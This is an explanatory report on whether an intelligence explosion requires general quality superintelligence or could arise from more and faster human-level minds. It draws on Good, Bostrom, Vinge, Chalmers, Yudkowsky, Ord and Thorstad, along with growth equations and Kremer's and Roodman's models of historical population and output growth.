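# Does an intelligence explosion require general quality superintelligence, or could more labour and more speed be enough?

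## What is an intelligence explosion, and in what ways can a mind exceed ours?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical feedback process in which intelligence produces more intelligence, so that progress accelerates. In the usual scenario, people build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that help with the research behind the next systems, which then help even more. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. AI companies already use their systems to write code and run experiments for the systems that will replace them. Writers disagree about whether the process could become explosive and what sort of mind that would take. Some think it needs minds better than ours in kind, while others think minds of ordinary ability would be enough if there were enough of them or they ran fast enough.

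### Good's argument

The phrase goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. His argument then takes only a few steps:

1. People build one ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine does it better than any person.
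3. It designs a machine better than itself.
4. The new machine is a better designer too, and the process repeats.

Human intelligence, Good concluded, would be "left far behind".

Good's argument doesn't guarantee an explosion, because each machine could be better than the last while the improvements themselves shrink. If the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent better, which designs one 5 per cent better, which designs one 2.5 per cent better, and so on, the series levels off about a fifth above where it began. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) described a version with acceleration, in which a "seed AI" makes a smarter version of itself, each cycle is faster than the one before, and radical superintelligence arrives within weeks or hours. This acceleration is an extra assumption that isn't part of Good's definition. Good also argued only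 that a machine better than us at everything would set off an explosion, which leaves open whether something less could.

B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that building a machine with human intelligence would be pointless, since it is easier to produce human brains by having children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he saw the value in better minds, and thought that anyone able to build the ordinary machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. Bostrom's essay notes that artificial minds are easy to copy and that each copy starts with everything its predecessors learned, whereas a person needs some twenty years of upbringing and schooling before doing any research. This supports a different reply to Bowden, that even a machine of ordinary human intelligence could be worth a great deal if copies are cheap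 to run.

### Faster minds, more minds, better minds

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary written for an online reading group on the book, compares them to three ways a baker can improve: baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes.

A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, but much faster. The simplest case is a whole brain emulation, a working software copy of a brain, running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a passage of the book in which an emulation at 10,000 times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that speed equal about four and a half years of uninterrupted work, which is enough time for a thesis. The thesis need not be beyond the ability of an ordinary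 doctoral student.

A *collective superintelligence* is a large number of lesser minds, organised so that together they far outperform any existing group or individual across many general fields. A large accounting firm, an example from AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, shows the principle on a modest scale, since it gets through accounts faster than any single accountant could. Ten million well-organised copies of one competent engineer might be the superintelligent version. If machines communicated tightly enough, it would be a matter of definition whether there was one machine or several, as Good (1962) remarked in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*.

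The word "existing" in the definition of the collective form makes the present the standard of comparison. Compared with Pleistocene foraging bands, humanity today would come close to qualifying. Bostrom's earlier definition, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain, such as holding a real-time conversation. Whether humans have already created a superintelligence of sorts, simply by multiplying and organising, therefore depends partly on which of his definitions one adopts.

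A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. We have no examples of such work, so Bostrom illustrated the idea by comparing humans with other animals, and people who have a certain cognitive capacity with people who lack it. For example, two farmers can agree to plant a field next spring and split the harvest, but chimpanzees have no language in which to make such a deal.

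The three forms of superintelligence offer different advantages even in small tasks. *Superintelligence 5* observes that a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would be only a little faster than one. More minds help most when the work splits into parts, and the people working on those parts then have to communicate. It isn't obvious what "ten times better" would mean for quality. Bostrom thought any of the three forms could in time bring about the others, so that all have the same "indirect reach", but that tells us little about how long it would take.

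Generality is separate from all of this. A chess engine has superhuman quality because it finds moves no grandmaster would find, but only in chess. It cannot plan an experiment or design a better chess engine. Good's machine and Bostrom's superintelligence are both general by definition, the first covering all intellectual activities and the second every significant cognitive domain. But Good's argument directly uses only one ability, the design of machines. A system with superhuman quality at AI research and nothing else would satisfy the second step of his argument, if such a system is possible. It may not be, because research draws on many skills, including reading other people's work, judging which problems are worth the effort, and noticing when a result is too good to be true.

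### What is it that explodes?

People use "explosion" to mean rapid growth in the ability of the best single mind, in the total amount of thinking done, or in the pace of technology.

I. J. Good wrote about two kinds of explosion. In 1965 he described one in the ability of machines, and three years earlier he had described one in science. In the earlier work, he suggested that if we could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then for many times the cost we could probably build the equivalent of a human baby, and for a little more, a baby Newton. We could educate it, teach it how it is made, and ask it to design a larger and cheaper machine. The result would be "an explosive development in science", by which Good meant progress far faster than ever before. If machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling, he thought the main hope for explosive progress would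 lie in specially bred men and women of genius.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, insisted that the quality of the best mind is what counts. His essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) discusses John von Neumann's remark that technology was approaching a "singularity". Vinge thought von Neumann meant only "normal progress". For Vinge, superhuman intellect was the essence of the event, and without it the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. Defining the event this way makes it almost true by definition that it requires quality superintelligence.

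Recent economic models mostly track the total amount of thinking. In the usual set-up, as the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) describes it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, AI systems do research about as well as people and become more efficient over time. Doubling their efficiency lets the same computer chips do the work of twice as many researchers. No individual mind gets cleverer, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". He considers it something of a lower bound on what might happen, because at every point the AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent, and the best course would presumably mix gains in efficiency and intelligence.

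Suppose a laboratory grows from a thousand researchers to a million, all of the same ability. The total amount of thinking rises a thousandfold, the ability of the best single mind stays the same, and the pace of technology increases by an amount we can't work out from the headcount alone. Two people could disagree about whether this is an intelligence explosion and both describe the laboratory correctly, because they have different quantities in mind. Much of the disagreement about intelligence explosions is of this kind and disappears once each person says which quantity they mean. The remaining factual question is whether growth in the total amount of thinking, without any improvement in the minds doing it, can cause runaway technological progress.

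How fast progress appears also depends on the scale. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the standard rating. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio between two players' scores gives the odds that one beats the other. Ord points out that the same history is exponential on that measure. Some narrow measures can even become infinite without an intelligence explosion. For example, the average time a system works between mistakes on one kind of task becomes infinite once it stops making them, though the system may still be very poor at everything else.

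### The growth equation

Much of the mathematical work starts from one equation:

**rate of change of A = k × A<sup>p</sup>**

Here A is the quantity that is supposed to explode, k sets the overall pace, and p governs how strongly the current level of A feeds back into further growth. (Ord calls the exponent r, but other writers use r for the returns to research, so this report uses p.) If A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 per year, A initially grows at 10 per cent a year for any value of p. After that, its growth rate depends on p.

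| Years until A reaches | p = ½ | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 13.9 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 36.6 | 20.8 | 8.8 |
| 16 | 60.0 | 27.7 | 9.4 |
| 1,000 | 612 | 69 | 9.99 |

If p is ½, A keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last, and the growth rate falls from 10 per cent a year to 5 by the time A reaches 4. If p is 1, every doubling takes 6.9 years. If p is 2, the growth rate reaches 40 per cent a year when A is 4, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doublings then take 5 years, 2.5 years, 1.25 years and so on, which add up to 10 years, so A passes every finite number within ten years.

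A one-off increase in speed or manpower acts like multiplying k by ten, which divides every figure in the table by ten but leaves the shape of each column unchanged. To produce an explosion, the extra speed or manpower has to keep growing as A grows, and p represents that growth. A one-off increase may still do harm. Ord notes that a tenfold speed-up of AI research would pack a decade of progress into each year.

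When p is close to 1, it is also hard to tell whether it is above 1. The first doubling takes 6.7 years if p is 1.1 and 6.9 years if p is 1, and few measurements of AI progress are good enough to tell those apart. Yet under the equation, A becomes infinite after a hundred years if p is 1.1, but never does if p is 1.

Growth is *exponential* when its percentage rate is constant, as it is when p equals 1. Growth is *superexponential* when its percentage rate keeps rising, and *singular* when the growing quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. The standard case of singular growth is hyperbolic growth, which the equation gives for any p above 1.

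Growth can be superexponential without being singular. People have treated the two as the same because they always occur together in this equation, but Ord shows that this comes from the choice of A<sup>p</sup>. If A<sup>p</sup> is replaced with A × log A, the growth rate still rises without limit, but A stays finite at every date. Such a formula could arise if A counts researchers and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of their number, because colleagues help one another a little. In general, growth is singular if the times needed for each small gain in A, all the way to infinity, add up to a finite total. The total is finite for A<sup>2</sup> but infinite for A × log A.

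Ord gives a more practical example, in which some measure of AI ability, A, grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 in the next, 30 in the one after, and so on. A would then grow as e<sup>0.05t²</sup>, with t in months. It would be about 1,300 times larger after a year and some three trillion times larger after two, but it would always remain finite, even though the growth looks like a run-up to infinity.

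Singular growth looks even less likely because feedback comes in rounds. Each round, say from one AI model to its successor, takes some time, which Ord calls the *generation time*. Unless that time shrinks quickly towards zero, only a finite number of rounds fits into any finite period, and a finite number of finite improvements can't add up to infinity. Ord therefore treats superexponential growth without a singularity as the default. He also doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The equations apply only for a time, and some limit on chips, data or intelligence itself would slow growth before the singularity. In practice, an intelligence explosion means a long period of superexponential growth, and the debate is about what could sustain it.

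### The two views

The *quality requirement* is the claim that only general quality superintelligence could drive a recursive intelligence explosion. More researchers, or faster ones, would speed up the discoveries that minds like theirs can make, but on this view recursive improvement stalls unless the minds themselves get better across all domains.

The *labour-and-speed view* is that more minds of existing ability, or faster ones, could drive an intelligence explosion if the technology they produce makes still more or faster minds possible. Its defenders see a precedent in human population growth, where people no cleverer than their ancestors invented better ways to produce food, the food supported more people, and more people had more ideas.

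## Why might only a general quality superintelligence set one off?

A problem can be hard enough to defeat any number of people who aren't clever enough to solve it. The case for the quality requirement treats the design of better minds as a problem of this kind. No author appears to have set out the whole argument, so the version here is a reconstruction from several writers:

1. Insight limits how far anyone can get in designing better minds. Minds of a given quality will miss some discoveries however long they work.
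2. Extra copies and extra speed add no insight. They only bring forward what existing minds would have found anyway.
3. Narrow systems cannot redesign themselves, because designing a mind takes many different abilities.
4. The feedback loop therefore closes only if each generation of minds is better than the last across the board.

Vinge came closest to the first two claims, at least on speed, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) argued that better ways of thinking matter more than faster hardware, and described how a limited system could fail to improve itself. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) explained how each generation of better minds could build the next. But Chalmers argued that better minds would be enough, not that they were necessary, and Yudkowsky thought that much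 less than all-round superiority would be enough. The quality requirement's claim that only general quality superintelligence would do comes from combining their arguments, and it is the hardest part to defend.

### Vinge's dog

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. *Weak superhumanity* was his term for speed superintelligence. *Strong superhumanity* is something more, though he found it hard to say exactly what. To show the difference, he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. At a million times normal speed, the thousand years would take less than nine hours, but the dog would presumably still not have learned algebra, and a million dogs would do no better than one.

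The example suggests that speed can't supply an ability that a mind lacks altogether. It applies to human researchers only if designing superintelligence is as far beyond them as algebra is beyond dogs, and Vinge gave no argument that it is. Dogs also pass on very little of what they learn, so a second century of dog life would be much like the first, whereas people build on earlier work. Yudkowsky points out that the eleventh century differs from the twenty-first mostly because people have had time to make one discovery after another. Even if extra speed only brought forward what we would have found anyway, it could bring forward a thousand years of technology.

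Vinge added that if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind and *then* ran it at high speed, we might see something different. A dog can't do the rewiring, but researchers who build AI are trying to do something similar. Elsewhere in the essay, Vinge also gave speed a lot of credit. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, whereas people can try out possibilities in their heads. He expected that running these simulations much faster would take us as far from our past as we are from other animals.

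Some ideas may still be beyond us. Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* supposes a "General Intelligence Theorem", on which a mind at human level can think about anything thinkable. The idea is inspired by the fact that a universal computer can imitate any other if it has enough time and memory. In the same way, a person with unlimited paper and patience could simulate by hand the mathematician John von Neumann, whom many considered the cleverest person of his time. Yudkowsky objects that this person would not come to understand von Neumann's linear algebra, and that an immortal mouse would meet the same standard. He accepts that every future technology we can now imagine seems within human grasp, but thinks this is weak evidence that greater powers of abstraction would not help.

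For the feedback loop to work, however, human-level researchers only have to be able to find the next improvement in AI, even if there are other ideas they could never think of.

### What better brains have bought

Yudkowsky's own case concerns what he calls returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much thinking ability people or machines gain by using it to improve minds. He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A chain reaction dies away if each neutron leads to fewer than one new neutron on average, and grows if it leads to more than one. Fermi's reactor reached 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. If a small share of the neutrons had not been delayed, the same figure would have meant a doubling every tenth of a second. A self-improving AI would likewise fizzle or explode depending on how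 much each improvement contributes to the next, and the delay between improvements would set the pace.

Human civilisation has long used its discoveries to make more discoveries, but agriculture, science and computers never let people enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or redesign how their brains work. An AI could do the equivalent of all three, so Yudkowsky expects it to improve much faster than civilisation has. He thinks better algorithms will matter more than speed, noting that the planet's dominant species doesn't have the fastest neurons.

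Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. Our brains are about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and use a fifth of the body's energy. If better wiring had merely let our ancestors do the same thinking more efficiently, evolution should have shrunk the brain to save energy. Because the brain grew, he infers that better wiring made extra brain tissue more useful. Improvements also did not take longer and longer to arrive. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and brain size rose at a steady or slightly increasing rate. If a process as slow and blind as natural selection met no sharply diminishing returns, he argues, researchers who could improve themselves should do far better.

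Natural selection didn't get better at its job as brains improved, though, and a self-improving AI would. To see what difference this makes, suppose that a mind's ability, A, depends on the total design effort that has gone into it, and that the effort added each year is proportional to A. The exponent p in the growth equation then depends on how ability responds to effort:

| Ability grows in proportion to | p | Resulting growth |
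|---|---|---|
| the square root of total effort | 0 | a fixed amount each year |
| total effort | 1 | exponential |
| the square of total effort | 1½ | explosive |

Yudkowsky interprets the fossils as showing returns that are linear or moderately better. He accepts that the apparent acceleration may reflect only stronger selection for intelligence, in which case the returns are linear and p is 1. The fossil evidence is far too coarse to show whether p for AI would be above or below 1. He expects engineers to find it easier than evolution did, because foresight lets them reach designs that evolution hardly ever finds, such as the freely rotating wheel.

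The comparison with chimpanzees also doesn't separate the effect of better minds from the effect of more minds. Humans landed on the Moon and chimpanzees didn't, but there are far more humans, and language and writing let them pool what they know. Yudkowsky himself raises the objection that if most of the human advantage came from crossing a threshold after which knowledge could accumulate, a further gain in intelligence need not produce another jump of that size. He replies that it would be odd if a species as young as ours had already passed every such threshold, and that printing seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing had. He also imagines thousands of copies of Einstein who could transfer skills directly to one another. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks humanity is near the limit, but it doesn't favour quality in particular, because the Einsteins would be a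 collective superintelligence.

Evolution is a more direct problem for the claim that insight limits the design of minds, because it produced human minds by brute force, without any insight. Yudkowsky cites an estimate that natural selection went through 10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>40</sup> organisms before producing humans. The typical number might be far higher, because there are observers to make such estimates only on planets where the search succeeded. Computer programs that imitate evolution had designed radio antennas by 2013, but nothing close to a spider's brain. Insight therefore saves an enormous amount of searching, and without it the search may require more computation than anyone could supply. But if searching can make up for missing insight even in part, extra copies and extra speed are more valuable than the argument allows, because they make more searching possible.

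### How narrow could the first system be?

A system that did only AI research might be able to redesign itself, though a chess engine can't. According to Chalmers, an explosion needs some ability, G, such that a system with more of it is proportionately better at creating systems that have it. G doesn't have to be general intelligence, and he suggests programming ability as an example. Other abilities will grow along with G if they correlate with it. The correlation can be indirect, since a gifted programmer might be able to create a system with some ability that the programmer lacks. A narrow system could therefore produce general ones.

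Chalmers treats a lack of correlation between abilities as a real obstacle, since programming ability might increase greatly without a comparable gain in solving scientific or social problems. He also allows that two abilities might amplify each other only in combination, which could support the quality requirement. If programming skill helps only alongside good judgement about experiments, and that judgement helps only alongside wide knowledge of mathematics and hardware, the "narrow" system starts to look general. But it is hard to see how the list of required abilities could grow to cover nearly every intellectual domain. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that is very good at computer science but not yet good at manipulating people.

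He does think that a system can be too limited to improve itself. Mice would have trouble doing better than chance at modifying mice. A compiler, which translates other programs into machine code, can make code run faster, but running one on itself over and over doesn't set off an explosion. An AI may contribute very little until it can do computer science, and people may have to do most of the work until then.

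Yudkowsky guesses that the threshold for an intelligence explosion lies well above an improved compiler and well below a "fast parallel von Neumann", an AI as able as von Neumann that explores computer science for longer, and along more lines at once, than any earlier designers. He reasons that if such an AI couldn't build something better than itself, humans couldn't either. He regards Good's ultraintelligent machine as sufficient "but far more than necessary".

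The fast parallel von Neumann is a human-level mind with more speed and more labour, but no ability that some human hasn't had. So although Yudkowsky expects better algorithms to drive most of the explosion, he thinks more speed and labour at the human level would be enough to start one, if an explosion is possible at all.

### Chalmers's generations

Chalmers gave Good's argument a more careful form. He calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He also stipulates that extra speed alone doesn't count as extra intelligence, so the argument is about quality from the start. It goes roughly as follows:

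1. If AI+ exists, some system was the first AI+ and is more intelligent than its creator. Call the difference δ.
2. Each system in the series can create another that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ.
3. Enough steps of at least δ lead to AI++.
4. So if there is AI+, there will be AI++, unless something such as a war or a decision to stop gets in the way.

For example, if δ is a ratio of 1.1 and AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence, 49 generations are enough. The argument depends mostly on the claim that each system can create a sufficiently better one. Chalmers bases this claim on a *proportionality thesis*, according to which an increase in intelligence leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

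The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking improvements levels off. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, a 2012 reply to his commentators, answered that his argument defines δ in a way that rules out shrinking steps. This is correct, but Chalmers acknowledged that it leaves open whether real systems could keep taking steps of that size.

A teacher at one of his talks suggested a parallel. Suppose we trained a superteacher who was better than every existing teacher at every kind of teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". This reasoning has the same form as Good's, yet hardly anyone would expect the result. A teacher who is 10 per cent better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and the human brain limits what any teacher can achieve. AI design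 may differ in both respects, but someone has to show that it does.

Proportionality doesn't guarantee acceleration either. If each generation is 10 per cent better than the last and takes equally long to build, intelligence grows exponentially, with p equal to 1. Chalmers's case for acceleration rests partly on speed. He argued that the later steps would come quickly because the systems would run on much faster hardware than brains, and he described a "speed explosion" in which each generation also runs faster than the one before. He also suggested that a 10 per cent gain in intelligence might well lead to a gain of more than 10 per cent in the next generation, which would produce acceleration through quality alone.

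### Thorstad's objection

Chalmers used Alan Turing as evidence for such large returns. He thought the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. It can't show that returns would stay high over many generations of self-improvement.

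Thorstad also accuses Chalmers of switching between intelligence and the ability to design things. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer. Restating the argument in terms of design ability alone doesn't help much, because it isn't obvious that Turing's machines had any design ability, or that the gap between Turing and an average person was small.

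There are also reasons to expect the returns to fall. Researchers use up the easy ideas first, and a single slow part can hold back a whole process. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm without limit but can't speed up the last tenth, the whole runs at most ten times faster. Thorstad adds that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. The chess and Go results are weaker evidence than they look, because the Elo scale is logarithmic. Chalmers had noticed the general problem that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on another. Thorstad can fairly ask which measure advocates have in mind, and they haven't agreed on one.

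In Bostrom's model, the rate of improvement in intelligence equals the design effort divided by *recalcitrance*, the effort that one more unit of intelligence requires. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows only exponentially. To get an explosion, Bostrom assumed that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that doubling intelligence halves the effort needed for the next unit. He supported this with the steady doubling of computer performance, which he treated as the product of roughly constant effort. Thorstad points out that the effort wasn't constant. Keeping up the pace in computer chips took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

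Large language models illustrate one way proportionality could fail. They learn by imitating text, and people of ordinary ability wrote nearly all of it. Suppose a model twice as able needs twice as much training text, and the text has to come from systems at the new level, which take twice as much computation to run. Each generation then needs four times as much computation as the one before. If computing power only doubles between generations, each generation takes twice as long as the last, and ability rises by roughly a fixed amount per year.

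These assumptions are crude, and they fail where a computer can check the answers, as it can in much of mathematics and programming. In those subjects, a model can make many attempts, keep the successful ones and learn from them without a more able teacher. But it could improve more slowly in subjects without such checks, and the gains would then not be general enough to meet the quality requirement.

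The best available reply to Thorstad draws on both Chalmers and Yudkowsky. Chalmers needs proportionality to hold only for one class of systems, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence, perhaps a hundred, so a later slowdown wouldn't matter. The hominid fossils cover millions of years of improvement, not a single moment. But they show natural selection improving brains, and there is no similar record of better minds designing still better ones, which is what the thesis is about. Thorstad is right that advocates have assumed the thesis. Chalmers came close to agreeing when he called it the key issue and regretted that none of his commentators had concentrated on it. If the thesis is false, better minds could be necessary for an explosion and still not be enough.

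Chalmers argued that even if human thinking is already close to the best possible algorithms, speed and numbers alone might produce something very close to AI++. He imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, did in five years. He thought such a being would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. Vinge had used a dog to suggest the opposite, that speed alone can do little. Chalmers's argument preserves something like an intelligence explosion by dropping the quality requirement.

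### Indirect reach

Bostrom thinks each form of superintelligence could in time build the others. This is a reply to the claim that copies and speed only bring forward what existing minds would have found. If existing minds would eventually have worked out how to design better minds, extra labour and speed would bring that discovery forward too.

This is a problem for anyone who defends the quality requirement, because someone has to build the first quality superintelligence. If people can build it, more people, or AI systems of the same ability, could presumably build it sooner. If people can't, more minds like theirs may not help, but then it is unclear how an explosion would start.

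Chalmers notes that emulating a brain more accurately doesn't make it more intelligent, so emulation alone can't get beyond human level. But emulated researchers running on fast hardware or in large clusters might find another route past human level much sooner than we would. Vinge thought that large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users as a superhuman intelligence. He expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech allows, and even to copy and merge parts of themselves. On that view, a group of minds that is connected well enough gradually becomes a better mind.

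Equal indirect reach is a weak property, because ordinary human intelligence has it too if we can eventually build any form of superintelligence. What matters is how long that takes. Suppose the first real gain in quality requires ten million researcher-years of human-level work. Ten thousand researchers would need a thousand years. A million AI researchers running at ten times human speed would need one year if the work divides perfectly. If it divides badly, or the money for chips runs out, they might never achieve that gain.

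If they do get there, an explosion can start without general quality superintelligence. Better minds might still be needed in the later stages, but the fact that they were driving progress by then wouldn't prove it, because people would presumably use such minds once they existed, whether or not more labour and more speed could have kept the explosion going. To defend the claim that only quality superintelligence will do, someone would have to show that growth from labour and speed runs out before the first gain in quality or soon after it. That depends on how much faster research goes as the number of researchers grows.

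## Did the growth of the human population already behave like an intelligence explosion?

For most of history, the human population tended to grow faster as it got larger. Defenders of the labour-and-speed view have this precedent in mind. More people came up with more ideas, which helped produce more food, which supported more people, and this loop seems to have made technology accelerate for thousands of years.

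### How the loop works

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a model of the loop from two assumptions:

1. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many people there are. Twice as many people make twice as many inventions, everyone can use them, and each one improves technology by a fixed percentage.
2. Technology limits population. When people have more than they need to get by, the population grows until income per person falls back to its old level.

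In symbols, N people with technology A produce A × N<sup>α</sup> units of output on a fixed amount of land. The exponent α is below 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Income per person is A × N<sup>α−1</sup>. If population adjusts to keep income per person constant, N is proportional to A<sup>1/(1−α)</sup>. Kremer thought that 1−α, the share of output that goes to landowners, was about a third at most. With a share of a third, N is proportional to the cube of A, so doubling A lets the same land support eight times as many people.

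Because inventions come in proportion to people, technology grows at a percentage rate proportional to N. Population grows at a fixed multiple of that rate, so its own percentage growth rate is also proportional to N:

**rate of change of N = c × N × N = c × N<sup>2</sup>**

This is the growth equation with p equal to 2, which gives hyperbolic growth. If the population starts at N<sub>0</sub>, it equals N<sub>0</sub> / (1 − cN<sub>0</sub>t) after t years and becomes infinite when t reaches 1/(cN<sub>0</sub>).

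For example, suppose a population of one billion is growing at 0.5 per cent a year. In this model it reaches two billion after 100 years, four billion after another 50 and eight billion after another 25, and it becomes infinite after 200 years. Animal and bacterial populations don't grow like this. Bacteria with plenty of food double at fixed intervals, and once food runs short, a larger population grows more slowly.

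Growth can still be hyperbolic if inventions are less powerful than Kremer first assumed. He also considered inventions that each add a fixed amount to technology, and so a smaller percentage than the last. The growth rate of population is then proportional to N<sup>2/3</sup>, and p is 1⅔. Population growth still accelerates despite these falling returns because each doubling of technology supports so many more people. The labour explosion that Ord describes has weaker feedback, since doubling the efficiency of AI systems only doubles the number that the same chips can run. If each discovery added a fixed amount to efficiency, AI labour would grow only exponentially. AI research with the same returns therefore need not be explosive, even if human population growth was.

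There is some direct evidence that technology limited population, as Kremer's second assumption requires. The economists Ashraf and Galor compared countries between the years 1 and 1500 and found that better technology and more productive land led to denser populations but had no significant effect on living standards.

### Fitting the curve

Kremer tested the model against estimates of world population from a million years ago to 1990. If the model is right, a graph of the growth rate against population should be a straight line through zero. Using 37 observations, he found that the growth rate rose by 0.524 percentage points for every extra billion people, and that the fitted line passed through zero within the margin of error. Population accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates.

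The table compares Kremer's growth rates with the ones his slope implies. Each actual rate is the average from one date in his series to the next. The last row uses World Bank figures from the statistics site Meanwhile's *Globe*.

| Year | Population (millions) | Actual growth (% a year) | Growth implied by the slope (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045 | 0.002 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
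| 1000 | 265 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 1200 | 360 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 2025 | 8,220 | 0.9 | 4.3 |

Some of the misses have obvious causes. For example, world population did not grow between 1200 and 1300 because the Mongol conquests reduced China's population from 115 million to 86 million. But the 92 per cent figure makes the fit look better than it is, because it depends heavily on the large movements at the end of the series. When Kremer gave more weight to growth rates averaged over longer periods, the figure fell to 62 per cent, though the slope hardly changed.

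A close fit also doesn't prove that population was the cause. Technology might instead help people find more technology, regardless of how many people there are. Kremer calculated that for this to produce the same curve, each doubling of technology would have to make it improve about eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but no such acceleration followed.

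Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois, had fitted a curve of this kind in 1960. They reasoned that crowded animals compete with one another, whereas people can communicate and form coalitions. A large enough coalition might act like a single player in a game against nature, and do better the more members it had. From 24 estimates covering about two thousand years, they derived a formula in which world population equals 179 billion divided by almost exactly the number of years left until late 2026. (The exponent on the number of years was 0.99, not 1.)

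The three engineers announced that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, and the calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, adds that von Foerster did not believe in the doomsday and expected society to find some way to control its numbers. But the trend had been so steady that, by the engineers' calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the population figures of his own time, and Napoleon to within 30.

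The formula worked until the 1990s, according to *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026). For mid-2025 it gives about 130 billion people, roughly sixteen times the actual 8.22 billion. Population growth had stopped accelerating in the 1960s, as people grew richer and had fewer children.

### Was there one smooth curve?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC back to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He also examined several other sets of estimates, including recent archaeological ones, and found very little evidence of hyperbolic growth before modern times. Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel thinks a one-off change fits the evidence at least as well as a trend that had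 been under way for ten thousand years. He also suspects that Kremer's model overstates how much innovation contributed to growth before the Industrial Revolution.

A small error in the estimates can make the acceleration disappear. In a comment on the essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the population estimate for AD 1 could easily be wrong by a factor of one and a half. With Kremer's figure of 170 million, growth averaged 0.037 per cent a year over the ten thousand years before AD 1 and 0.061 per cent over the next fifteen hundred years. With 255 million, the rates become 0.042 and 0.034 per cent, and growth appears to slow slightly.

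David Roodman (2020) made the best statistical case for a single growth curve in a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He used the value of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and built a model in which chance events such as plagues and inventions affect later growth. Actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of ten thousand simulated histories. Starting from the 2019 level, output in the model reaches infinity in 2047, give or take sixteen years.

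Roodman then tested whether the model could have predicted output at each date from the data before it. Actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 exceeded the output in at least 90% of the simulations, and Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model implies. Roodman's data also can't settle the argument about ancient population. Most people before 1800 lived close to subsistence, so estimates of early output are largely estimates of population. The output estimate for 10,000 BC is four million people multiplied by $400 each. Kremer and Roodman both used population figures from the historians Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who half-jokingly admitted that they sometimes pulled numbers "out of the sky".

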